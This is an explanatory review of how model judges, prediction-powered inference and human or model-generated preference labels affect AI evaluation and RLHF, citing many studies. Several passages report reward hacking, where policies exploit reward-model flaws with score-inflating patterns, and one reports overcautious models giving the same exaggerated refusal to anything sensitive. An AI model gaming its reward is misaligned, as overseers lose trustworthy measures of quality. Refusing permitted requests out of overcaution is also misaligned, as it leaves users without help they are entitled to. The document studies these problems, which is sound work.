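Suppose qualified reviewers have time to mark 200 of a model's answers right or wrong, while a model judge (an AI model that rates other models' outputs) can mark any number at almost no cost. The developer wants to estimate the share of all the model's answers that are right. The judge's verdicts can improve the estimate, but if the judge is no more accurate than the model under evaluation, even unlimited verdicts combined with the 200 human labels can't make it more precise than 400 human labels alone would.

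### Why verdicts alone give a biased answer

Let $b$ be the model's true accuracy, $p$ the share of its right answers that the judge accepts, and $q$ the share of its wrong answers that the judge rejects. The judge then accepts a share $bp + (1-b)(1-q)$ of all answers. Subtracting $b$ gives the bias:

$$\text{bias} = (1-q)(1-b) - (1-p)\,b$$

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts right answers that it rejects. They cancel only by chance. If a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, it will rate an 80% accurate model as 84% accurate, and a million more verdicts would make that estimate more precise without correcting the error.

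Rankings can go wrong too, because the bias differs from model to model. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) describes an extreme case. A judge gets 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions right and scores other models by how often their answers match its own. Each of those models also gets those questions right, plus some that the judge gets wrong. A model with 85% accuracy disagrees with the judge on 5% of the questions and so scores 95%. A model with 90% accuracy scores 90% and a perfect model scores 80%, so the ranking is exactly reversed.

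A model judge also distorts real rankings, though less. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which scored 79% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, to grade the ten models that led that test in July 2024. The resulting ranking differed strongly from the true one.

A model judge's rate of agreement with experts is a poor guide to how well it compares models, though developers often cite it to defend their judge. A judge that agrees with the truth 85% of the time could overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15, so without further assumptions it can reliably rank two models only if they are more than 30 points apart. Leading models usually differ by a few points at most. A judge with low agreement can still rank models well if its mistakes are random. In one of Dorner and colleagues' tests, a simulated judge that gave a random wrong label 40% of the time still ranked the models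 almost perfectly.

### Correcting the verdicts

The human labels can remove the judge's bias. Suppose the judge marks 10,000 answers and accepts 84% of them. Reviewers mark another 200 answers, drawn at random from the same source, and find 160 (80%) correct. The judge accepts 170 (85%) of the same 200, so its acceptance rate on them is five points too high. Subtracting five points from 84% gives an estimate that 79% of the 10,000 answers are correct.

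On average this procedure gives the right answer however bad the judge is, because the error in its verdicts appears in both places and cancels. The labelled answers must be a fair sample, and the developer must not have tuned the judge on them, since its measured error would then be too small. The procedure also treats the human labels as correct, so any error the reviewers share stays in the estimate.

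Statisticians published a general version in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference (PPI). Dorner and colleagues report that Chaganty, Mussman and Liang had proposed an essentially equivalent correction in 2018 for the automatic text-quality metrics of the time, and that it improved data efficiency by only about 10%.

The original form of PPI has a weakness. If the judge is poor, subtracting its measured error adds more noise than the verdicts remove, and the developer would have done better to ignore the judge. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with this by giving the correction a weight $\lambda$. For a simple average, the estimate becomes

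$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i \;+\; \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde s_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde s_i\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is the human label on answer $i$ (1 for right, 0 for wrong), $\tilde s_i$ is the judge's verdict on it, $n$ is the number of answers with human labels, and $N$ is the number with verdicts only. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the original correction, and $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge. The bracket compares the judge's acceptance rate on the large set with its rate on the labelled answers. If the judge accepts a higher share of the labelled answers, the labelled sample was probably easy, and the formula moves the human average down.

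### How much the correction saves

With unlimited verdicts, the average over the large set is exact and adds no noise. The variance of the estimate is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[\mathrm{Var}(s) - 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(s,\tilde s) + \lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\tilde s)\Big]$$

This is a quadratic in $\lambda$, with its lowest point at $\lambda = \mathrm{Cov}(s,\tilde s)/\mathrm{Var}(\tilde s)$. Substituting that value leaves

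$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{n}\,\big(1-\rho^2\big)$$

where $\rho$ now stands for the correlation between the judge's verdict and the truth. Human labels alone would give $\mathrm{Var}(s)/n$. So $n$ labels with the judge's help are as good as $n/(1-\rho^2)$ without it, and the share of labels that the developer saves is simply $\rho^2$.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Each label counts for | 200 labels count for | Labels needed in place of 1,600 |
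|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 267 | 1,200 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 392 | 816 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1,053 | 304 |

The last column starts from 1,600 labels because that many are enough to measure an accuracy of 80% with a typical error of one percentage point. A judge with a correlation of 0.5 saves only a quarter of those labels. Saving nine in ten would require a correlation of about 0.95.

Extra judge verdicts soon add little. At a correlation of 0.9, ten verdicts per human label make each human label worth 3.8 labels used without a judge. A hundred verdicts raise that to 5.0, and an unlimited supply raises it to 5.26. Beyond that limit, only more human labels will reduce the error. Halving the typical error takes four times as many human labels, with or without a judge.

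For measuring an average, the 1,600 labels are enough whether the system produces ten thousand answers a week or ten million, so reviewers don't have to keep pace with volume as they do when they check outputs one by one. Their work still grows with the number of models and tasks. The developer has to estimate the judge's bias again for each new model, because it can change.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that no unbiased estimate (one that is right on average) can have lower variance than the weighted correction, if it uses $n$ randomly chosen answers with both a human label and a judge verdict and $N$ more with only a verdict. The proof uses the Cramér-Rao bound, which limits how precise an unbiased estimate can be. It assumes that labels mark each answer as right or wrong, and it treats the judge as a black box, without modelling which prompts the judge is more likely to get wrong.

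The guarantee also assumes the best value of $\lambda$, which the developer has to estimate from the same few labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which estimating $\lambda$ added substantial uncertainty when labels were scarce.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues' main theorem, which they presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025, concerns judges at the frontier, where the newest model may be better than anything available to judge it. Let $A$ be the judge's agreement, the share of its verdicts that match the truth. If

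$$0.5 \le A \le b$$

then $\rho^2 \le 0.5$, so each human label can count for at most two.

For example, suppose the model gets 980 of 1,000 answers right and the judge's verdicts are also correct 980 times. The most useful judge that makes 20 mistakes rejects all 20 wrong answers and 20 right ones. Every answer it accepts is right, and half of those it rejects are right. The variance of a single answer's correctness is $0.98 \times 0.02 = 0.0196$ before the verdicts are known. Afterwards, only the 4% of answers that the judge rejected are uncertain, each with a variance of 0.25, so the average variance falls to $0.04 \times 0.25 = 0.01$. The verdicts remove 49% of the variance, so each human label counts as 1.96 labels.

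The full proof shows that no other pattern of mistakes does better. For fixed values of $A$ and $b$, the correlation is highest when the judge either rejects every wrong answer or accepts every wrong answer. Accepting them all never gives $\rho^2$ above $1/9$. Rejecting them all gives the pattern in the example, where $\rho^2$ approaches one half only as the model and the judge both approach perfection. An inequality in the paper's appendix implies a tighter cap of $2b$, so a judge no more accurate than an 80% accurate model can make each label count for at most 1.6 labels.

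The condition $A \le b$ means that the judge is no more accurate at judging than the model is at the task. For yes-or-no questions these are the same skill, since anyone who knows the answer can mark one. For tasks such as writing a proof, they may differ a great deal. A rule that accepted every answer would agree with the truth a share $b$ of the time, so the theorem covers judges whose agreement is no better than that rule's. If the model is right 95% of the time, this includes many good judges. On a hard test where the model is right only 40% of the time, rejecting every answer would give 60% agreement, and the limit does not apply to a judge with 80% agreement.

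Dorner and colleagues point out that the theorem also applies when the cheap verdicts come from crowdworkers instead of an AI judge. If the crowd's majority vote is less accurate than the model under evaluation, a developer with a fixed set of expert labels could at most double the effective number of those labels, no matter how many crowd labels it bought. This may be the theorem's most important consequence for whether more labels can replace qualified reviewers.

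### Savings in practice

The savings that Dorner and colleagues calculated from real verdicts were mostly below a factor of two. On MMLU, the largest possible gain was often well below two, and it exceeded two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts had compared chatbots' responses in pairs and GPT-4 was the judge, the gain came close to two for some models but never reached it. The theorem doesn't guarantee this result, because win rates are often near 50%, well below GPT-4's agreement with the experts. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the gain stayed below two even when the strongest model they tried judged the weakest.

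The gain rose a little for every evaluated model when the researchers replaced the judge's yes-or-no verdicts with the probability that Llama 3.1 405B, the judge, gave to the model's answer. It slightly exceeded two for a model that was 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for a stronger model. The researchers also checked MMLU's 57 subjects separately, in case a judge that was weaker overall was much better in some of them. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the gain did not exceed two in any subject.

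The worst case is a judge whose mistakes include all of the model's. In the yes-or-no example, where every model answers correctly whenever the judge does, the judge accepts all of a model's wrong answers because it gives the same ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that each human label can then count for at most 1.125 labels. Averaging can't remove this kind of error, for the same reason that it can't remove a mistake reviewers share.

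These judges are now two years old, but in October 2026 Choi and colleagues published results for newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They had eight models judge one another's answers, which gave 56 pairings on each of two tests, MMLU-Pro for text and MMMU-Pro for questions with images. Using the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only six of the text pairings and none of the image pairings. The best result came from GPT-5.5 judging the far weaker Llama 3.1 8B, where each human label counted as much as 1.45 labels without a judge. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, its verdicts were correct 84% of the time, yet each label counted for only 0.25, so the developer would have needed four times as many labels as without a judge.

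That last figure could not occur with well-weighted PPI, which falls back on the human labels when a judge is unhelpful. Choi and colleagues use a different correction. They use the human labels to estimate how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers, then work backwards from its acceptance rate to the model's accuracy, so the labels don't count as direct evidence of accuracy. But the calculation is also generous, because it lets the developer choose how many right and wrong answers to label before anyone knows which answers are right. The results don't test Dorner and colleagues' bound, but they are little evidence that better judges have made human labels dispensable.

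Choosing which answers to label can help about as much as using a model judge. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's reported confidence and labelled a random sample from each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.46 points. Plain random sampling would give an error of about 2.8 points with 200 labels, and would need roughly 250 to match the grouped sample. Taking equal numbers from every group, including the tiny ones, raised the error to 4.56 points, which is worse than plain random sampling.

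### Judges stronger than the model

The limit is higher when the judge is better than the model it evaluates. If the judge makes $\epsilon$ times as many mistakes as the model, with $\epsilon$ at most 1, Dorner and colleagues show that each human label can count for at most $2/\epsilon$ labels. A judge that makes half as many mistakes could in principle make each label count for four, and one that makes a tenth as many could make it count for twenty. The measured gains suggest that real judges usually fall well short of these limits.

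A developer can use such a judge for a cheap model that is already in wide use, or for a task where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Neither helps much with the newest model on the hardest tasks, where qualified reviewers are scarcest. The developer doesn't have to know in advance whether the judge is strong enough, because they can estimate the correlation from the labelled answers and set the weight $\lambda$ accordingly.

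### Knowing the judge's error rates

A different way past the limit is to know something about the judge that the human labels didn't provide. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, work out what happens when the developer knows exactly how often the judge flags bad outputs and how often it wrongly flags good ones. Their variance formula implies that $n$ human labels and $N$ further verdicts are together worth

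$$n + \rho^2 N$$

human labels. Every verdict is now worth a fixed fraction of a human label, and the total has no ceiling.

Suppose a model fails on 25% of prompts, and a judge model flags 90% of the failures and 10% of the good outputs. The judge's verdicts then have a correlation of about 0.76 with the truth. The developer has 100 human labels and 10,000 verdicts from the judge.

| Method | The 100 human labels count for |
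|---|---|
| Ignore the judge | 100 |
| Estimate the judge's error rates from the labels, then correct its verdicts | about 130 |
| Weighted PPI | about 230 |
| Know the judge's error rates exactly | about 5,800 |

In the second row, about 98% of the remaining variance comes from estimating the error rates from only 100 human labels. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, call the resulting loss the "Oracle Gap". They study certification, in which a developer must show that a model's failure rate is below some threshold while keeping the risk of passing an unsafe model below, say, 5%. With 100 human labels and 10,000 verdicts, every practical method they compared did worse than a hypothetical one that knew the judge's error rates. They accept less statistical power than the best forms of PPI offer in return for a method that shows how the judge errs.

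Developers rarely know a judge's error rates exactly, and assuming the wrong rates biases their estimate of how often outputs fail. In the invented case, the judge flags 30% of all outputs. If the developer assumed that it wrongly flags 5% of good outputs when the true figure is 10%, they would estimate the failure rate at about 29% instead of 25%, and further verdicts wouldn't correct the error. Shen and colleagues prove that such a bias persists however much data the developer collects in the same proportions. They also show that when failures are rare, an accurate false-alarm rate matters more than an accurate detection rate. With a 2% failure rate, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate shifts the estimate 49 times as far as an equal error in the assumed detection rate.

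Shen and colleagues estimate a plausible range, rather than an exact value, for each of the judge's error rates. They then look for the failure rate that best explains all the labels and verdicts within those ranges. Their method accepts a small bias to reduce noise, so Dorner and colleagues' result on unbiased estimates doesn't apply to it. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. A version that treats confident and unconfident verdicts separately reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. If the error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 1.4 times as many labels. The benefit was largest when labels were few.

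That's a useful improvement, but it falls far short of the last row of the table because Shen and colleagues calculate the intervals from the same human labels, without adding outside knowledge. They list reusing error rates from one task on another as future work. Doing so would require evidence that a judge's error rates stay the same when the task or the model changes, and gathering that evidence also takes human labels.

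### Training is a different problem

All these results concern measuring the average quality of a fixed model. Training needs a signal for each response, which a corrected average doesn't supply. Knowing that a judge is five points too generous overall doesn't reveal which of the answers it accepted are wrong. Similarly, a good estimate of a deployed system's failure rate doesn't identify the individual failures. Training also changes the model, so the judge's error rates measured beforehand may no longer hold, especially if the model learns to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts.

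In other ways, training tolerates judge errors better. A judge that overrates every response by the same amount has a large bias, but it still ranks two responses to the same prompt correctly, which may be all that training needs. The factor of two therefore doesn't limit how much a policy could gain from model-generated labels, or guarantee any gain.

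## Experiments that vary the amount of preference data

Extra labels in RLHF can make the reward model better at predicting people's choices, and they can make the policy trained against it better at its tasks. Researchers have measured the first effect far more often, because it takes only a reward model and some held-out comparisons, while measuring the second requires training policies and judging their output. A reward model's accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the chosen response the higher score. In most of the experiments below, this accuracy rises slowly with each doubling of the data, while policies improve early and then gain very little.

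A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons has a ceiling because the people who labelled them disagree. Suppose two reviewers agree on 73% of pairs, as the researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study did. If every pair is equally contentious, each reviewer takes the majority view 84% of the time, since $0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$, and a reward model that always predicted the majority view would score 84%. If reviewers agree completely on the clear pairs and choose at random on the rest, the best possible score is only 73%. So a reward model whose accuracy levels off between 73% and 84% may already be predicting individual labels as well as possible.

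### Early accuracy curves from human labels

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 of their human comparisons of summaries. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8%. If these are percentage points, the three doublings from 8,000 to 64,000 added about 3.3 points, and matching one doubling of model size would take about three times as many comparisons. Labellers had already spent thousands of hours on the training set, so the next 1.1 points would have taken thousands more. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data was approaching the accuracy of a single human.

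Optimising against such a model was still unsafe. The researchers trained policies against an earlier version of the reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. Gao and colleagues later measured this over-optimisation with a gold reward model.

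In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic researchers extended the curve to about 140,000 comparisons of a chatbot's responses, using reward models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They measured this over a single pass through the data, which avoids training a separate model for each dataset size. The trend was more regular when they treated comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and less regular on some other data, including Stiennon and colleagues' summaries.

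The Anthropic researchers also tested whether a policy was exploiting its reward model. They split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained a policy against the first reward model and scored it with the second. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the first rose above the second, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit flaws in the reward model it was trained on. Larger reward models were more robust. The researchers warned that the two reward models might share flaws, which this test can't detect.

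Meta reported the most optimistic of the early curves in *Llama 2* (2023). Its researchers trained reward models of several sizes on human comparisons that accumulated in weekly batches. Accuracy was still rising when the data ran out, which they took as a sign that more labelling would improve it further. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) puts the amount of data at 2.9 million examples. Meta's reward models were most accurate where labellers had marked one response as significantly better and least accurate where they had found the two nearly equal, as one would expect if disagreement between labellers limits accuracy. The curve is harder to interpret because the data was collected over time, so later points differ from earlier ones in the age of the data as well as the amount.

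The gain from doubling a dataset also depends on the dataset. Shen, Sharma and Qin trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples. The best of them, PKU-SafeRLHF, gave an average gain of 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling, depending on the reward model, with larger models gaining less.

These gains are on held-out examples from the same dataset. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, more data often brought no improvement and sometimes lowered the score. In one comparison, training on 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF gave better results than training on 140,000 from Anthropic's public dataset. Accuracy on held-out labels can therefore rise steadily while the reward model gets no better in general.

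The three researchers also flipped 30% of the training labels at random. The reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, but their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. Accuracy depends only on which response scored higher, so it doesn't reflect most of this loss of confidence. A policy, however, trains on the scores themselves, and Razin and colleagues' result suggests that training is slow when scores barely differ. The errors were random, as in Aouad and colleagues' experiment, so the test doesn't measure the effect of mistakes that reviewers share.

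### Fifteen million forum votes

Paid labels are too expensive for anyone to extend these curves very far. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, a study from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, used votes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, instead. For each question they picked two answers at random with different vote totals and treated the one with more votes as the preferred response. This gave them about 15 million pairs, on which they trained reward models of 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. (Another very large preference dataset of 2025, the one behind Skywork-Reward-V2, relied heavily on model-generated labels.)

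The reward models were tested on 12 sets of comparisons from other sources and scored by Bradley-Terry loss, where lower is better. The results depended on the kind of judgement each test required.

| Kind of test | What the reward model had to do | Effect of more training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Reject well-written answers that are wrong, incomplete or off the topic | Loss fell steadily at every model size |
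| Objective | Pick the correct answer in mathematics, coding, science and similar tasks | Loss fell on all tests for the 72-billion model; mixed results for the 7-billion model; no benefit for the smallest |
| Subjective | Predict the choices of chatbot users, trained annotators or GPT-4 | Loss soon stopped falling, and sometimes rose, at every model size |

The first two rows give some reason to expect that more labels will help. A reward model trained on votes that people cast for ordinary reasons on a public forum learned to spot errors in material the voters never saw. Wang and colleagues suggest that some well-known weaknesses of reward models, such as favouring polished but unfaithful answers, may come from too little training data. The objective tests also show that a plateau is easy to misread. A team that had trained only the smallest model would have concluded that more votes don't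 help a reward model judge mathematics, when the limit was the size of the model.

Wang and colleagues attribute the results on the subjective tests mainly to style. Very early in training, the reward model already predicted the vote in 82% of pairs where voters had preferred the longer answer, but in only 57% where they had preferred the shorter one. The first figure then stayed about level, while the second rose with the logarithm of the number of pairs. The model quickly learned that longer answers tend to win and spent most of its training learning the exceptions. If the people or models judging a test favour length for its own sake, a reward model that has lost this bias will score worse on that test.

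To check this, Wang and colleagues adjusted the scores for length and formatting. The adjustment made a large difference on the choices of chatbot users and GPT-4, but almost none on those of the trained annotators, whose curve was also flat, and even after the adjustment more training pairs brought no improvement. The researchers leave the question open. Style can be only part of the explanation, and perhaps forum voters and the people behind these tests want different things from an answer.

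The researchers then used the reward models to choose responses. A 7-billion-parameter chat model wrote 256 responses to each prompt, the reward model picked one, and an AI judge rated it. On the benchmark AlpacaEval, the 72-billion-parameter reward model's choices were best after only 0.6 million training pairs. On Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark, its choices kept improving until 10 million. The reward model picked shorter responses as its training went on, which may have helped more on Arena-Hard, where the judge is instructed to value concise answers, than on AlpacaEval, where the judge is asked only which answer a person would think best. The benchmarks also use different prompts, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap. A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval would have stopped at 0.6 million pairs and left out more than nine tenths of the data that improved results on Arena-Hard.

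Easily collected forum votes can also replace some careful labels. Wang and colleagues compared ordinary starting models with models already trained on the forum data by training both on purpose-made preference datasets. The table shows the 72-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy, adjusted for style.

| Purpose-made pairs | Test | Without forum votes | With forum votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | Users' choices | 64.8% | 66.7% |
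| 7,000 | Mathematics | 69.9% | 77.2% |
| 800,000 | Users' choices | 68.1% | 68.9% |
| 800,000 | Mathematics | 79.4% | 83.0% |

The votes helped most when purpose-made labels were scarce and when the questions had right answers. On users' choices, increasing the number of purpose-made pairs from 7,000 to 800,000 added only 3.3 points without the votes and 2.2 with them. The two datasets came from different sources, so these figures don't isolate the effect of size, but they fit the slow growth in the older curves.

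Forum votes are unusual labels because each total can combine the views of many unpaid people, often with knowledge of the subject. Few developers could find such a crowd to judge unpublished proofs or changes to a company's private code.

### What happens to the policy

The returns from more preference data look worse for trained policies. In the fullest set of experiments, from December 2024, Hou and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI trained more than 20 models of 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters.

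Hou and colleagues first varied the reward model's training data, using 11,000 mathematics questions and labels that marked each solution right or wrong. They enlarged the dataset by adding either questions or solutions to the same questions, then tested the reward model by having it pick the best of 4 or 64 solutions to new problems. Both kinds of data helped, but for a dataset of any given size, more questions worked better than more solutions. For example, training on all the questions with 5 solutions each produced a better reward model than training on one eighth of the questions with 40 solutions each, although both datasets had 55,000 examples. They describe the gain from adding questions as nearly linear, with no plateau in the range they tried.

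This would be useful advice for a team with few qualified reviewers, but the experiment doesn't account for the time each label takes. A reviewer who has understood one hard problem can judge several solutions to it fairly quickly, but has to start from the beginning with each new problem. The advantage of new questions would therefore be smaller per hour of review than per label, and might disappear.

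Hou and colleagues next trained 9-billion-parameter policies against reward models of two sizes. For each prompt, the policy generated several responses and learned from all their scores. The table gives results with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. MATH and GSM8K test mathematics, GPQA tests graduate-level science, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

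| Reward model | Responses per prompt | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RLHF) | – | 48.2 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 85.3 | 71.4 | 50.7 |
| 9 billion | 4 | 51.4 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 85.0 | 71.0 | 52.3 |
| 9 billion | 16 | 52.8 | 31.5 | 24.3 | 85.5 | 71.1 | 53.0 |
| 32 billion | 4 | 53.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 86.5 | 70.4 | 53.5 |
| 32 billion | 16 | 53.3 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 87.2 | 69.4 | 53.6 |

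Going from 4 to 16 responses per prompt raised the average score by 0.7 points with the smaller reward model and 0.1 with the larger one. The biggest improvements came between 1 and 4 responses. On AlignBench, a test of general preferences, performance dropped significantly at 16, and the smaller reward model gave better results than the larger one. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have overfitted to noise in the preference labels.

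Adding more prompts also had limited benefit. In a run with more than 200,000 prompts, the score from the reward model rose throughout, but results on mathematics and programming improved quickly and then levelled off. Larger policies also gained less from the same reward model. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest.

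Part of the plateau came from the training method. Using the reward model to pick the best of several responses improved results much more than training the policy on the same number of responses. The reward model could evidently select better answers than the policy learned to give, and extra labels wouldn't have fixed that.

In a later ByteDance study, which Shen and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, more training data did harm. Their first run with millions of newly collected prompts brought no gain, and test scores declined after peaking at around 3,500 training steps. To find out why, the researchers examined their reward model's scores for responses to the new prompts. The model compared each response with a reference answer, and a score of 0.5 meant a tie. About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, meaning that the reward model preferred the policy's response to the reference.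 When the researchers read the responses, they found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the references and contained patterns that inflated the score. This reward hacking was more common and more severe at higher scores.

They therefore kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, reasoning that these were harder to learn and harder to exploit. Combined with early training on mathematics and coding, this raised the larger model's overall score from 34.0 to 35.4 on their harder test set and from 64.4 to 67.6 in a human evaluation. But when Shen and colleagues raised the share of new prompts from 10% to 20% and then 50%, performance fell noticeably. They concluded that good training prompts are scarce.

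The way they chose the prompts makes a decline likely. They took the lowest-scoring prompts first, so each increase added higher-scoring prompts, which they say are easier to exploit. The experiment therefore changed the quality of the prompts along with the number. Adding random samples of different sizes would have separated the two effects.

Either way, the result concerns prompts, not reviewers. The researchers added no human comparisons, so the result doesn't estimate what more human labels would add.

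One other result in the study bears indirectly on human judgement. Test scores improved throughout training on tasks where programs could check the policy's answers, for instance by running its code. They improved until about step 2,800 where the reward model had a known correct answer to compare with. They improved only until about step 2,100, and then declined, where the signal came from a reward model fitted to human preferences. We would expect this if learned human preferences were the weakest part of the system. But the tasks also differed, since creative writing has no answer to check, and that may explain part of the difference in scores.

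### Reviewers as one cause of a plateau

Testing whether reviewer capacity limits the value of labels would require holding that capacity fixed while varying the number of labels, and none of these experiments does so. When researchers train on a small part of a dataset and then on all of it, the reviewers may be the same, but the full dataset took more of their time. Stiennon and colleagues' largest training set, for example, represents roughly eight times as many hours of judgement as their smallest. Their curve shows the return on more reviewer hours at a constant pace. It doesn't show what happens when a team can't get more hours and can only produce more labels by judging faster.

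The people giving feedback can also change. At Anthropic, about 20 crowdworkers supplied roughly 80% of the early data. The researchers then kept a selected group of workers and hired others. They write that the distribution of crowdworkers "was not held fixed" and that quality probably improved. They note that this complicates judging their later rounds of training, in which the newer data came from newer models as well as a changed workforce.

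Most datasets also lack the information needed to measure shared error. Estimating how strongly reviewers' mistakes are correlated requires several people's choices on the same pair of responses. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) needed such choices to fit a reward model to each user's taste in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. They found that most available datasets don't have them, and used language models to simulate most of their users.

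Their study includes a rare case in which the judge stays the same while the number of labels increases. Responses tailored to a simulated user beat ordinary ones 77% of the time after five answers from that user, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty. The gains shrank quickly, but the researchers had given each simulated user just two traits, so there was little to learn. The answers also expressed taste, which can't be wrong the way a verdict on a proof can.

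The best evidence about real reviewers comes from the Anthropic study, and it is mixed. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, crowdworkers agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time. Yet the largest reward model, trained on crowdworkers' labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. The difference and the sample are both small, but this result is what we would expect if many individual mistakes were independent and cancelled out in training. This suggests that training on many labels can produce a reward model somewhat more accurate than the people who supplied them.

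Other mistakes did not cancel out. The crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work, because they weren't expected to check facts in depth. The instructions for the harmlessness data caused a similar problem. The Anthropic researchers asked workers to pick the more harmful of two responses, so the comparisons taught the model what to avoid but very little about what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like. The models learned to give the same exaggeratedly cautious reply to anything remotely sensitive. For future work, the researchers proposed asking workers to pick the best response instead.

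A team whose curve has flattened can test the other explanations before concluding that its reviewers are the limit. It can train a larger reward model on the same labels. If that helps, the labels still contained unused information, as the forum votes did for the smallest model in *WorldPM*. It can also compare the trained policy with best-of-$n$ selection by the same reward model, where a wide gap would suggest that the optimiser is the problem. Neither check needs reviewer time. A third option is to spread the same number of labels over more prompts. If none of these helps, the labels become the most likely cause, and the team can compare a sample of them with judgements made after a much longer examination.

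An experiment on reviewer capacity itself would be expensive but simple. With 50,000 hours, a group of reviewers could produce 200,000 labels at fifteen minutes each or 25,000 at two hours each, and the researchers could train a reward model and a policy on each set. At Stiennon and colleagues' rate of 1.1 points per doubling, eight times as many labels would add about 3.3 points of accuracy, and the $\sqrt{\log M}$ law also implies a modest gain. The slower labels would be better if the extra care improved the results by more than that. The researchers would have to score both reward models on problems with known answers, because held-out labels made in fifteen minutes would favour the model trained on fifteen-minute labels. Stiennon and colleagues' rate comes from short summaries of Reddit posts, which a labeller can read in a minute or two, and it could be quite different for work that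 takes hours to judge.

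## Experiments that add model-generated labels

When human reviewers have no time left, a developer can still get more labels from a model. Experiments show that these labels can improve a reward model or classifier without more human labels, as long as the labelling model adds information that the human labels lack. That information may come from pretraining (the model's initial training on a large body of text), verified examples in its prompt, or an outside check such as running a program. In the largest experiment, adding twelve million pairs with unchecked labels did not raise the score, while adding pairs filtered with the help of human-verified examples kept raising it.

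### Early experiments with AI feedback

In *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's researchers had a model judge which of two responses was less harmful according to a short list of principles. They trained a reward model on about 183,000 of these comparisons and about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness. People wrote the principles and still supplied over 40% of the comparisons.

The general method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), the labelling model is usually one that developers have already aligned, or trained to behave as people want. Its labels therefore partly reflect earlier human feedback.

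*RLAIF* (Lee et al., 2023) compared model-generated and human labels on summaries of Reddit posts. Human raters preferred the summaries of a policy trained on model-generated labels to those of a supervised baseline about 70% of the time. A policy trained on human labels did about as well, and raters favoured neither policy when they compared the two directly. So model-generated labels can replace human ones on a task that almost any reader can judge. The result is weaker evidence about proofs or large code changes, where the labelling model may be as unreliable as an unqualified reviewer.

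In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI study, Burns and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a weaker model, at about the level of GPT-2. With an extra training term that rewarded confident predictions, GPT-4 came close to the performance of GPT-3.5 on standard language tasks, far above its labeller. But when the task was to predict which chatbot response people would prefer, plain fine-tuning usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap between the weak labeller and a strong model trained on correct labels. For example, if the labeller scored 60% and the strong model could have reached 80%, the fine-tuned model would score 62%. The preference result is less encouraging for RLHF, because predicting preferences is what a reward model does.

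### Weak and correct labels on one budget

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied whether the developer should spend some money on better labels, a question Burns and colleagues did not ask. They priced a correct label at one unit of an invented currency and a weak label at a tenth of a unit. A small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, supplied the weak labels, and Llama-3 8B was the strong model being trained. The tasks were yes-or-no versions of standard tests of reading and common sense. The researchers fine-tuned the strong model on weak labels first and then on correct ones, and looked for the best mix at each budget.

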